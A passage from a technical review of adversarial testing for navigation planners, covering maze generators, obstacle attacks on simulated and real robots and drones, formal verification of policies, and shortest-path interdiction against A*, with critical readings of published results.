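| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

DEGen has the highest average in every column, but its lead is convincing only for the largest mazes. On plain mazes it leads replay with MNA by four points, which is about the size of the uncertainty. At 17 by 17 it leads by one point, although Mead and colleagues describe its advantage at both larger sizes as substantial.

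The comparison also gives every method the same number of updates, even though DEGen took 26 hours, compared with seven for replay and six for ACCEL. For small mazes, replay or ACCEL with the new estimate is therefore probably the better choice.

In some cases, changing the estimate mattered more than changing the generator. Replay's score rose from 0.29 to 0.84 on the small key mazes when MNA replaced MaxMC. But in a box-pushing puzzle where most random levels are impossible, ACCEL with MaxMC did best. Cho et al. and Mead et al. didn't test each other's methods, so it isn't clear whether TRACED or DEGen is better on mazes.

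DEGen depends on the target's limited view. A VIN receives the entire map before its first move, so the generator would have to build the whole map at once and would lose most of its advantage.

### Testing a planner that has stopped learning

Training an adversary against a fixed planner predates PAIRED. In a maze example in *Learning to Design Games* (2017), the adversary holds the agent's current policy fixed and redesigns the maze to make the agent's path longer. The adversary is rewarded as much for lengthening the shortest path as for making the agent take a longer route than necessary. Against a perfect planner, it would build the maze with the longest shortest path it could.

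On a small grid, a tester can subtract the shortest path and doesn't need an antagonist. Breadth-first search can find the best possible route, counting turns as moves if the target has to turn. A 13-by-13 grid with four directions has at most 676 combinations of cell and direction, so this takes almost no time. If $U^*_\theta$ is the return of that route, the adversary's reward is

$$U^*_\theta-\mathbb{E}\left[U^\theta(\pi^P)\right]$$

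on a solvable map and zero on any other. The tester doesn't have to rely on the target's value estimates or treat maps it never solves as impossible. A total failure on a simple maze earns a high reward, as it should, whereas MNA and learnability would give it zero.

If the target sees only part of the map, the tester should also run another agent with the same view. Breadth-first search uses the full map to find the shortest route, whereas the other agent's results give some idea of what is possible with a partial view. On the forked corridor, the two agents would do badly about equally often, even though the search would find a short route.

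With DEGen, the tester has to check that the maze contains a goal, because the generator can place at most one and a run may end before it does. If there is no goal, failing to find one doesn't indicate a fault in the target. The tester also has to run the target again on the finished map, because the generator built that map in response to the target's choices during a single run.

When the target is frozen, the adversary no longer has to keep finding new mazes. Once it finds one that reliably defeats the target, it can build that maze every time. A tester who wants to find several different faults could reward the adversary only for mazes that differ from those already found, or store mazes in an archive like the one Bhatt and colleagues used.

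The adversary's success rate is also a poor measure of how often the target fails on ordinary maps. Rutherford and colleagues measure this without training an adversary. They draw 10,000 random solvable maps, run the target ten times on each, select the few per cent where it performs worst, and report only the results of fresh runs on those. In their maze experiments, most training methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but Sampling for Learnability was clearly better on the worst maps.

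Random sampling can still miss rare layouts that a trained adversary would find, so a thorough test would use both. If the planner was trained against an adversary, the tester should freeze the planner and then train a new adversary against it. Testing on mazes designed for an earlier version of the planner would leave open whether a new adversary could defeat the current one, the same doubt that remained when Chen and colleagues tested their retrained agents on old baffles.

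## Moving obstacles in continuous scenes for robots and drones

Planners for robots and drones often receive no map, only the distances measured by range sensors or a depth camera. The robots and drones move through continuous space, where obstacles can have any position, size and speed, so an attacker chooses numbers instead of grid cells. A stationary round obstacle takes three numbers, two for its position and one for its radius. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes the obstacles in front of a simulated car this way. A moving obstacle takes five, because its velocity has two components. Four moving obstacles take 20 numbers, and trying every combination of ten values per number would take 10<sup>20</sup> runs.

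Unlike a grid cell, which is either free or blocked, an obstacle in a continuous scene can move ten centimetres to the left, so the attacker may be able to use gradients to find which direction would hurt the robot most. This works only while small shifts have small effects. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) shows four simulated drone flights between two obstacles, with the right-hand obstacle in a slightly different place each time. Two of the flights were safe, one came too close to an obstacle, and one crashed.

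Obstacle speed can have equally uneven effects. *ClearNav* (2026) tested a drone policy at five obstacle speeds, with the same obstacle layout and headings each time, and reported collision rates of 16.7%, 20.8%, 50.0%, 29.2% and 62.5%. An attacker who changed the speed in small steps could get stuck at the third speed and miss the fifth, where the collision rate was highest. There appear to have been 24 runs at each speed, so part of the dip at the fourth may be chance.

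### Collisions, near misses and unavoidable crashes

On a grid, most attacks aim to stop or delay the planner. In a continuous scene, the attacker usually wants a collision, and a common score for the search is the minimum clearance,

$$c=\min_{t,i}\left(\lVert p(t)-o_i(t)\rVert-r_i-r\right),$$

where $p(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$, $o_i(t)$ is the centre of obstacle $i$, and $r$ and $r_i$ are their radii. The robot collides if $c$ reaches zero. Because $c$ shrinks gradually, a search can tell a near miss from a wide pass before it has found any crash.

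When obstacles move, a tester has to check whether the robot could have avoided the crash, and the existence of a free path is not enough to show that. Suppose a robot with a radius of 0.3 metres and a top speed of 1 metre per second is 5 metres from an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. If the obstacle heads straight for the robot at 10 metres per second, the robot has about half a second to move 0.8 metres sideways, so no planner could avoid the crash. At 2 metres per second, the robot would have two and a half seconds, which is more than enough time to get clear.

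Running another planner under the same conditions is a practical way to check whether a drone can escape a scene. *OmniRisk* (2026) tested drones against six obstacles moving at 10 metres per second, with 50 trials for each planner. The FAPP planner avoided the obstacles in 8% of trials and the paper's own learned planner in 84%, so a drone can escape most such scenes. A tester who ran only FAPP might have concluded that it couldn't.

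Counting different failures separately also helps. *TASC* (2026) compares two versions of a learned planner for a service robot, one trained with crowds of varying size and the other always with seven pedestrians. In a crowd of five, the fixed-crowd version hit pedestrians slightly less often (3.5% of runs against 4.5%), but it hit walls about three times as often (6.0% against 1.9%) and reached the goal less often (89.3% against 93.4%). Counting only collisions with pedestrians would have made the worse planner look better. The fixed-crowd version comes from a single training run, so the ranking might change if it were retrained.

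### Moving traffic with the critic's gradient

Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used gradients to move real obstacles while an agent trained. Their agent learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that, like A3C, trains both a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of the state value (the "critic"). The attack has two parts. The first takes the agent's observation $x$ and computes a nearby observation $x'$ with a lower estimated value:

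$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_xV(x)}{\lVert\nabla_xV(x)\rVert}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. The second part is a modifier $M$, which changes the actual state $s$ of the environment so that the agent really would observe something close to $x'$:

$$s'=M(s,x'),\qquad X(s')\simeq x',$$

where $X(s')$ is the observation that state $s'$ produces. An attack on the sensors would stop at $x'$ and leave the world as it was.

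For example, suppose the observation includes the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed relative to the agent, both on a common scale. If the critic's slopes for them are 0.3 and 0.4, the gradient has length 0.5. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the attack lowers the gap by 0.03 and the relative speed by 0.04, and the modifier moves the car closer and slows it down.

This requires a known link between each observed number and something the simulator can change. Schott and colleagues chose two tasks where the link is direct. In HighwayEnv, the agent drives as fast as it can without crashing on a four-lane road, and the modifier changes the positions and speeds of nearby cars. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a flapping bird through gaps between obstacles, and the modifier moves the obstacles up or down.

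Schott and colleagues first attacked a driving agent trained only in normal traffic. For small values of $\varepsilon$, the gradient attack reduced the agent's reward more than adversaries trained to move the cars did. For large values, the trained adversaries reduced it more because they could plan several moves ahead. Schott and colleagues also tried using the actor's gradient to increase the uncertainty in the agent's next move. This did less harm, perhaps because the uncertainty can be between two safe moves.

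They then trained agents under each attack and tested them, without any attack, in traffic twice as dense. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, agents trained against the critic-based attack did at least as well as agents trained in the dense traffic itself. Agents trained against the best of the trained adversaries drove about 2,000 metres, which was significantly worse. Results were similar in FlappyBird when the gaps shrank from 150 to 100 units. All results are averages over five training runs.

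The comparison somewhat favours the gradient attack. After an initial million training steps without attacks, every method had two million more, but the main versions with trained adversaries used half of those to train the adversary, so their agents had only half as much practice under attack. Schott and colleagues also chose the best $\varepsilon$ for each method by its results in the dense traffic, which the agents were supposed to meet only in the final test. A developer who didn't know the future traffic couldn't do this.

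A more basic problem is that a crash under this attack may not reveal a fault in the agent, because a slower car close ahead makes the task harder even for a perfect driver. Schott and colleagues required the modified state to be valid, but they don't report checking that the agent could still avoid a crash from there. The attack also moves away from failures that the critic doesn't predict. It follows the critic's gradient toward lower values, so it won't lead to a pattern of cars that the critic gives a high value, even if the agent always crashes there.

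### Shifting ellipsoids through a generative model

Many robots receive an image in which no single number represents an obstacle's position. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, therefore changed the scene through a generative model. In their simplest task, a robot crosses a flat area with ellipsoid obstacles. A neural network takes an overhead image and outputs the next 20 waypoints, and a conventional controller steers the robot along them. The network was trained to imitate the waypoints of a planner that was given the positions of all the obstacles, rather than by reinforcement learning.

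A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, describes each scene with a list of 20 numbers, $v$. Changing these numbers moves and resizes the obstacles in the picture. Every step from $v$ to the robot's control cost $J$ is differentiable, so the attacker can use gradients to find a changed list $\bar v$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal L=-J(\bar v)+\kappa\lVert v-\bar v\rVert^2.$$

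The first term rewards a high cost, which includes steering effort and deviations from the waypoints. The second penalizes scenes that differ a lot from the original. If one change raises the cost by 40 at a squared distance of 0.5, and another raises it by 60 at a squared distance of 2, the smaller change scores higher when $\kappa=30$ and the larger one scores higher when $\kappa=10$. Agarwal and Chinchali used $\kappa=30$ for this task and took ten gradient steps per scene. The obstacles typically moved into the robot's intended path.

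They then retrained the planner with 10,000 adversarial scenes and compared it with planners given other kinds of extra training data. The table shows how many of the 2,200 scenes of each type had a collision.

| Training data | Ordinary scenes | Larger, closer obstacles | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes only | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| With more ordinary scenes | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
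| With changes in brightness, contrast and blur | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| With adversarial scenes | 334 | 422 | 623 |

The attack raised the original planner's collision rate from 18% to 48%. Retraining on adversarial scenes then cut collisions in such scenes from 1,058 to 623, a 41% reduction. Agarwal and Chinchali report a 69% improvement because they divide the difference by 623 instead of 1,058. For the larger, closer obstacles, they report 38.6%, but the correct figure is 28%.

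The attacker designed the scenes in the last column for the planner as it was before retraining, as with Chen and colleagues' old baffles. The larger, closer obstacles give a fairer comparison, and with them, adversarial scenes reduced collisions by 14% compared with simple changes to the images.

An obstacle that forces a swerve raises the control cost even for a perfect planner. Agarwal and Chinchali could have separated this effect from the learned planner's mistakes, because they ran the full-knowledge planner on each adversarial scene to get correct waypoints for retraining. If that planner found a collision-free path, the scene was solvable. They could then have subtracted the cost of that path from the learned planner's cost and had the attacker maximize the difference, which is a version of regret.

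### Proofs about a policy's inputs

Searching for bad scenes can find failures but can't rule them out, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a given range. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies it to mapless navigation, where a robot has to reach a target without a map. The simulated robot's policy receives 15 distances from a laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of the target, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

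The tester writes a safety requirement, such as "if an obstacle is close in front, don't drive forward". The verification program then passes intervals of inputs through the network and calculates the range of possible outputs. If the range is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, that interval needs no further checking. Otherwise, the program splits the interval and tries again.

Here is a policy small enough to verify by hand. Let $f$ be the rescaled distance to the nearest obstacle in front, $l$ the distance on the left, and the forward speed

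$$y=\max(0,\,l-f)-0.5.$$

When the obstacle in front is close, with $f$ between 0 and 0.2, the speed should not be positive.

| Range of $l$ | Possible speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | undecided, so split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | always safe |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.2 to 0.25 | undecided, so split again |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | always unsafe |

At this point the program has proved that between 25% and 50% of the inputs are unsafe. Further splits would narrow this range to the exact answer, 40%. Corsi and colleagues call the percentage of unsafe inputs the Adversarial Rate. Computing it exactly becomes very hard for large networks. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. They used an approximate count first, then ran a full analysis where the rate was below 1%.

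They also counted collisions when the robot started near the unsafe inputs they had found. The table shows the results for five policies that differ only in their random training seed.

| Policy | Unsafe share of inputs | Collisions, ordinary starts | Collisions near its own unsafe inputs | Collisions near policy 0's unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
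| 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% | 1% |

The last column is the most useful for judging whether the planner is at fault. The other four policies crashed in only 1% to 3% of runs from the situations where policy 0 crashed in 23%, so those situations weren't unusually hard, even though starting a robot near an obstacle could make a crash more likely for any policy. In Ruderman and colleagues' search for mazes, by contrast, one agent's failures carried over to others. This may be because a difficult maze tests a whole route, while an unsafe input can depend on a quirk of one network's weights.

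Policies trained with TD3, a quite different algorithm, had unsafe shares of 1.0% to 6.5% and collided in 12% to 34% of runs near their unsafe inputs. Larger networks tended to have larger unsafe shares, averaging 1.7% for the smallest networks and 4.6% for the largest. Each average covers only four policies, and the differences between the smaller sizes are well within the spread.

The unsafe share is not a probability of failure, because it weights all combinations of the 17 numbers equally, while a robot encounters some constantly and others never. An unsafe move also doesn't always lead to a crash, because the robot may correct it at the next step. Policy 4's unsafe share is less than a third of policy 2's, yet the two collided about equally often near their unsafe inputs.

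A share of zero also wouldn't guarantee that the robot never crashes. The proof covers only the requirements that the tester wrote down, so a robot could obey "don't drive into a close obstacle in front" and still back into a wall. Corsi and colleagues didn't try to cover every possible collision in this task.

A collision in one scene doesn't show how the robot would behave in other scenes, but it does show that the robot can reach the dangerous input from its starting point and that the unsafe move causes a crash. A tester could also start with a set of sensor readings known to trigger an unsafe move and build a scene that produces them. For a laser scanner with 15 beams, a thin post at the right distance along each beam would reproduce almost any such set. The tester could then start the robot farther away and see whether it reaches that spot and crashes.

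### Obstacle scenes for learned planners in 2025 and 2026

*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* describes the most direct recent attack with a moving obstacle. An adversary controls the sideways speed of a box and earns more reward the closer the box gets to a simulated four-legged robot. The box moves almost at random at first, and its movement becomes more purposeful only when the robot is doing well enough. The test adds two static obstacles in random places. Robots trained this way scored 0.39, compared with 0.13 for ordinary adversarial training and zero for training with a randomly moving obstacle. The paper prints these scores with percent signs, but they are probably fractions, meaning 39% and 13%. Even the best robots failed most of the time, and without a stronger planner for comparison, it isn't clear in how many scenes the obstacles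 could have been avoided.

Most recent studies generate varied scenes rather than aim obstacles at a particular planner. Several found that planners have trouble backtracking. A reinforcement-learning drone in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) flew through dense forest at up to 3.8 metres per second but struggled in maze-like places. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same difficulty after 1,000 runs on random obstacle courses. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a wheeled robot trained on automatically generated maps failed in dead ends, but a version with memory got out of them.

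A lack of memory may explain that last result. To leave a dead end, a robot has to move away from the goal for a while, and without memory it may turn back as soon as the wall is out of sight. An attacker could exploit this with a U-shaped pocket of obstacles that opens towards the robot. A tester could look for this fault by comparing versions of the planner with and without memory in the same pocket.

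Generated scenes also need a solvability check, and the choice of check can hide failures. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) describes training a humanoid robot in cluttered rooms. The researchers first trained specialist policies, then looked through the scenes with low success rates and manually removed those that seemed impassable. Filtering test scenes this way could discard the worst failures.

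Limits on placement avoid this bias. *NavG* (2025) keeps corridors between 4 and 6 metres wide when it varies the obstacles at random. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026), a program analyzes an agent's path and moves furniture to make the next scene harder. If a move would put a chair inside another object, the program stops the chair at the last free position. This prevents overlaps but doesn't guarantee a way through, so a tester would still have to search for a path wide enough for the robot.

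Language models can also propose the scenes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses one model to write obstacle layouts as structured text and another to critique them. A simulator then runs the scenes, and the results guide the next proposals. The method needs no gradients, and the text descriptions may help engineers see what the failures have in common.

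### Drone-testing competitions

Some of the best figures for generated obstacle scenes come from the UAV Testing Competition, which has run since 2024. It tests PX4-Avoidance, open-source drone software whose planner does not learn. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Local Planner for UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2020) explains, the planner summarizes a depth image as a histogram of nearby obstacles, generates several collision-free paths, and picks one with a fixed cost function. The results therefore show how well the search methods work, not how fragile learned planners are.

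Shrinah and Eder won in 2025 with a rule based on that cost function, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). They put one wall across the drone's route, with a third of the wall on one side of the route and two thirds on the other. The planner tends to send the drone around the shorter side because that keeps it pointing closer to the goal. A second wall, at a right angle to the first, then forces the drone into an S-shaped path close to both walls.

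Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced most of the simulations with predictions. They described two box-shaped obstacles with ten numbers and trained a small neural network on 2,716 simulated flights through random scenes to predict the drone's minimum clearance. They then simulated only the scenes that the network predicted to be dangerous. Of 900 such runs, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with 265 of the 2,716 random scenes (10%).

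The fourfold gain is only approximate, because the random scenes all used one simple flight route and the selected scenes used three others. The predictions were also less accurate on those three routes, with typical errors of 0.7 to 1.5 metres, up from 0.5 metres on the original route, which are large relative to the 1.5-metre threshold.

Shrinah and colleagues count a scene as dangerous if the average clearance from obstacles over three simulations is below 1.5 metres, even if none of the flights ends in a collision. They use an average because the same scene can turn out differently each time. But clearances of 0.1, 2.4 and 2.4 metres average 1.6, so a scene with one near-crash in three flights would count as safe, while a scene with three flights at 1.4 metres would count as dangerous. Reporting the lowest clearance and the number of collisions as well would avoid this problem.

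Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, used an evolutionary search to place obstacles in front of a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. They treated its navigation programs as black boxes and don't say whether the programs learn. One experimental program completed 40.3% of the resulting missions and a newer one completed 71.2%. But the scenes were generated to challenge the older program, so the comparison favours the newer one.

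### From the simulator to the robot

A planner can fail in a simulator because the simulated sensors or motors behave unrealistically. The best check would be to build the scene where the simulated robot failed and run the real robot in it many times. Schott and colleagues, Agarwal and Chinchali, and Corsi and colleagues all measured failures only in simulation, so their results don't show whether real robots would fail in the same scenes.

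*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) gives indirect evidence from flights of a reinforcement-learning drone through three real obstacle courses. The drone reached the goal without touching anything in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. Both crashes on the densest course happened in cluttered pockets, which matches the failures in simulation. But this is only two crashes, and with six flights, the true success rate on that course could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

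Real tests are sometimes much easier than simulated ones. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone trained only with static obstacles succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated trials with dense moving obstacles. It then completed all ten real flights, but these involved only a single obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second. The real flights show that the policy works outside the simulator, but not that the 36 simulated failures were unrealistic.

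*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes replaying a real crash in simulation. A small drone with a policy trained by imitation hit an obstacle in a physical copy of a simulated course. When the researchers restarted the simulation from just before the crash, the same policy avoided the obstacle. They suspect the cause was differences between the simulation and reality in the drone's movement, sensor noise, motors and obstacle shapes. An obstacle search in that simulator could have missed this failure.

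Blind spots matter in both real and simulated failures. The drone that trained with static obstacles failed mainly when moving ones approached from outside its sensors' view. In *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026), a real drone hit a static obstacle that none of its three sensors could detect from that angle. The drone in *ClearNav* has one camera with an 89-degree view, so it can't see about three quarters of the directions around it.

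An attacker that can move obstacles freely and is rewarded only for collisions would probably find the robot's blind spots first. Such a crash may show that the robot is dangerous, but it is weak evidence against the planner, which can't steer around something the robot never detected. To test the planner, the tester could require each obstacle to be in view early enough for the robot to avoid it. A better planner with the same sensors might still prevent some blind-spot crashes by making the robot slow down or turn to look before moving.

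## Delaying a planner that does not learn: obstacles against A*

When a learned planner does badly on an attacked map, it helps to know how a planner without training would have done there. The standard choice is A\*, a search algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). A\* explores outward from the start. For each cell $n$ it has reached, it computes

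$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far to that cell and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. It always continues from the cell with the lowest total and stops when that cell is the goal. The estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Hart and colleagues proved that A\* with an admissible estimate always returns a cheapest path. Suppose it were about to stop with a path of cost 12 when a path of cost 10 exists. Some cell on the cheaper path would still be waiting with a total of at most 10, so A\* would have continued from that cell first.

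The number of rows plus the number of columns to the goal is an admissible estimate on a grid without diagonal moves. It is no longer admissible if a diagonal step also counts as one move, because a goal three rows and three columns away then takes three moves instead of six.

Adding an obstacle can't break the guarantee, because it can only raise the true remaining cost. An estimate that was never too high before the attack therefore won't be too high afterwards. A trained agent's value for a cell, however, can become far too optimistic as soon as a wall goes up beyond it. If A\* has the whole attacked map with correct costs, an obstacle can delay the robot only by lengthening the shortest path and slightly increasing computing time. If the obstacle appears after the robot has set off, it can also force the robot to replan.

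### A false obstacle in a warehouse

Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured such delays in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. They wanted to delay a robot without immobilising it, because a defence is less likely to detect a delay. They limited the attacker to one obstacle for the same reason.

The attacker runs A\* to get the robot's planned path. For each step of that path, it then places the obstacle there and reruns A\*, and it keeps the position that gives the longest new path. The obstacle has to be large enough to force a real detour but small enough to leave a way through.

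This search is exact for an obstacle that fills one cell, because an obstacle anywhere else would leave the planned path open. A larger obstacle may delay the robot more in a position the search never tries. For example, a three-cell wall centred one cell to the side of the path still blocks it, and might also close the gap the robot would otherwise use.

The obstacle exists only in the robot's cost map, the grid that records the penalty for crossing each place. Nothing changes in the building, so this is closer to the false walls in Ahmed's experiments than to an obstacle attack in the strict sense. The robot detours around empty space, but A\* has still chosen the best path on the map it received. A real crate in the same place should cause a similar detour if it entered the robot's map at the same moment.

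In simulation, a wheeled TurtleBot 3 drove from the centre of a warehouse to each of 23 destinations, three times without the attack and three times with it. Szvoren and colleagues then made the same comparison with a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, on three small courses.

| Course | Average delay | Delay as a share of normal time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.0% | 91.3% |
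| Real tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.1% | 100% |
| Real turn | 0.23 s | 1.8% | 100% |
| Real T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.7% | 100% |

Only the tunnel supports the abstract's description of the delays as more pronounced in the real world. Delays on the three real courses averaged 3.95 seconds and 32.5%, both below the simulated figures, and the tunnel accounts for 85% of the total real delay. On the turn, a normal run took about 13 seconds, so a difference of 0.23 seconds between averages of three runs could easily be chance.

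The success rates are even less informative, since the attack "succeeded" every time on the turn but hardly delayed the robot. Szvoren and colleagues themselves consider the size of the delay a more meaningful measure. The failures in the warehouse were partly due to timing, because the robot starts driving while the attacker is still trying positions and can pass the chosen spot before the obstacle appears.

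The layout explains most of the variation. In the warehouse, the search put obstacles in narrow passages and at corners, and the delays were large on the left side of the map, where the robot had little room. The delay also tended to shrink as the goal got farther away, which is plausible for a single obstacle because the length of the detour depends on nearby passages, not the length of the trip.

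### The worst places for k obstacles

With several obstacles to place, the attacker faces a problem called shortest-path interdiction. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, studied it for networks in which an attacker with a limited budget destroys or lengthens links. On a grid map, the attacker blocks cells instead. Let $F$ be the free cells other than the start and the goal, and let $\mathcal P(B)$ be the set of paths from start to goal that avoid a set $B$ of newly blocked cells. The attacker looks for

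$$D_k=\max_{B\subseteq F,\ |B|\le k}\ \ \min_{P\in\mathcal P(B)}|P|,$$

where $|P|$ is the number of moves in path $P$ and only sets $B$ that leave at least one path count. The attacker chooses the cells to make the path as long as possible, and the planner then chooses the shortest path that remains.

Here is an invented map small enough to try every possibility. The planner can't move diagonally.

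```
     A B C D E
 1   . . . . .
 2   S # . # G
 3   . # . # .
 4   . # . # .
 5   . . . . .
```

The top route takes 6 moves and the bottom route takes 10. Two more routes, of 12 moves each, start along one side and cross to the other through column C. Apart from S and G, the map has 17 free cells, which make 136 pairs.

| Shortest path after the attack | Single cells | Pairs of cells |
|---|---|---|
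| 6 moves | 12 | 66 |
| 10 moves | 5 | 25 |
| 12 moves | 0 | 16 |
| No path | 0 | 29 |

With one obstacle, the attacker does best by blocking any cell in row 1, which gives $D_1=10$. With two, $D_2=12$. Blocking A1 and E5, for example, sends the planner down the left side, up column C and along the top to the goal. One obstacle can therefore lengthen the shortest path by at most 4 moves, and two can lengthen it by at most 6.

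Two shortcuts can fail here. The first is to place one obstacle at a time. An attacker might start with C1, which ties for the best single cell, but every possible second obstacle then either adds no moves or blocks every route. The second is to try only pairs of cells on the original path. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) describes the brute-force search for two changes as a test of every pair of steps in the initial plan. On this map, all ten such pairs give 10 moves, because forcing a longer route requires putting the second obstacle on the detour.

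A correct search blocks a cell on the original shortest path, finds the new shortest path, and then blocks a cell on that one. An obstacle anywhere else would leave the current shortest path open. On this map, the search tries 5 × 9 = 45 pairs instead of 136, including all 16 of the best pairs.

The formula assumes a planner that always finds the shortest path. $D_k$ minus the length of the original shortest path is therefore the delay that $k$ optimally placed obstacles would cause even a perfect planner on a known map. It is also the most delay that the obstacles alone can cause. If a learned planner takes 20 moves on this map after the attacker adds one obstacle, at least 10 of those moves are planner excess, wherever the obstacle is.

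A planner can still choose an unnecessarily long route when its delay is within the ceiling. An obstacle in C3 leaves both the top and bottom routes open, so a planner that then takes the 10 moves along the bottom makes four more moves than necessary.

### How hard the search becomes

Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber (1995), in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*, proved that choosing the best $k$ links or nodes to remove is NP-hard, even when every link has length one. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size. *Contribution to Blocker and Interdiction optimization problems in networks* (2024) defines the reverse problem of finding the fewest nodes whose removal raises the distance to a given value, and reports that a closely related version is also NP-hard.

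These results are about networks in general. A grid without diagonal moves is planar, meaning one can draw it without any links crossing. According to *On Algorithms for L-bounded Cut Problem* (Kolman, 2017), the problem remains NP-hard on planar networks. That doesn't prove it is hard on grids, which are a special kind of planar network.

Kolman also gives an algorithm for planar networks that finds the fewest nodes to remove so that every remaining path is longer than $L$. Its running time is bounded by $L^{3L}n$, which is linear in the number of nodes $n$. But $L^{3L}$ is already $10^{30}$ for $L=10$, so the guarantee is of little practical use for ordinary routes.

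A small delay can be much easier to arrange. In *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges*, Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues (2018) report that finding the fewest links whose removal lengthens the shortest path by one takes polynomial time, but doing the same for an increase of two is NP-hard.

The boundary is different on a grid without diagonal moves. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so the paths between any two cells all have an even number of moves or all have an odd number. Any increase in the shortest path length is therefore at least two moves. To force that increase, the attacker only needs to block the smallest set of cells that touches every shortest path, which a standard minimum-cut algorithm finds quickly.

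Testers who add only a few obstacles can also solve the full problem exactly. If the shortest path has 24 cells between the start and goal, and the detours are about as long, the search along successive shortest paths takes about 14,000 path computations for three obstacles and 8 million for five, both feasible on a small grid. Ten obstacles would take about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. For larger cases, Israeli and Wood split the problem into one part that chooses what to attack and another that finds the shortest remaining path. This was orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole optimization problem directly.

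Even a simple spacing rule can help an attacker who has dozens of obstacles to place. In *Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption*, Zhou, Ceyhan and Charyyev (2025) scattered real obstacles and harmless decoys over a 101-by-101 grid, all of them discs with a radius of 4.5 cells. The navigator, which doesn't learn, had sensor readings of how likely each disc was to be real. It could accept a fixed penalty to find out for certain, and then replanned from its current position.

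Compared with uniformly random placement, evenly spaced discs raised the cost of the trip by up to 40%. Clusters lowered it by up to 25%, because they left open corridors. With decoys alone, the cost was highest when the discs' centres were 6 to 8 cells apart. Each disc is 9 cells wide, so neighbours at that distance overlap slightly and form a barrier without gaps, while tighter spacing would waste discs. Zhou and colleagues provide the random baseline that several attacks on learned planners lack, although their cost measure includes a penalty for checking discs as well as the distance travelled.

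### Obstacles that appear on the way

$D_k$ assumes that the planner has the attacked map before its first move. If the robot discovers an obstacle only when it reaches the neighbouring cell, it may have to turn back, and cells that were equally bad on the known map no longer are. On the 5-by-5 map, a robot that replans perfectly travels these distances:

| Blocked cell | Known from the start | Discovered from the neighbouring cell |
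|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 10 |
| B1 | 10 | 12 |
| C1 | 10 | 14 |
| D1 | 10 | 12 |
| E1 | 10 | 14 |

With E1 blocked, the robot makes four moves to D1, finds the way closed, and needs ten more to go back to column C and around the bottom. With D1 blocked, it finds out at the top of column C, so it wastes fewer moves.

The attack by Szvoren and colleagues ranks positions by the length of the path from the start, so it would rank all five cells equally. It could cause longer delays if it also counted the distance back from where the robot will be when the obstacle appears. Szvoren and colleagues observed that the robot could replan more efficiently when the obstacle appeared early.

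Computer scientists study this situation as the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a traveller learns of blocked roads only on the way. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026) uses the standard measure, the distance travelled divided by the shortest distance for someone who knew the blockages in advance. For the obstacle in E1, this ratio is 14/10 = 1.4. The planner excess is 4 moves, but the robot made no mistake, since it had no reason to avoid the top route.

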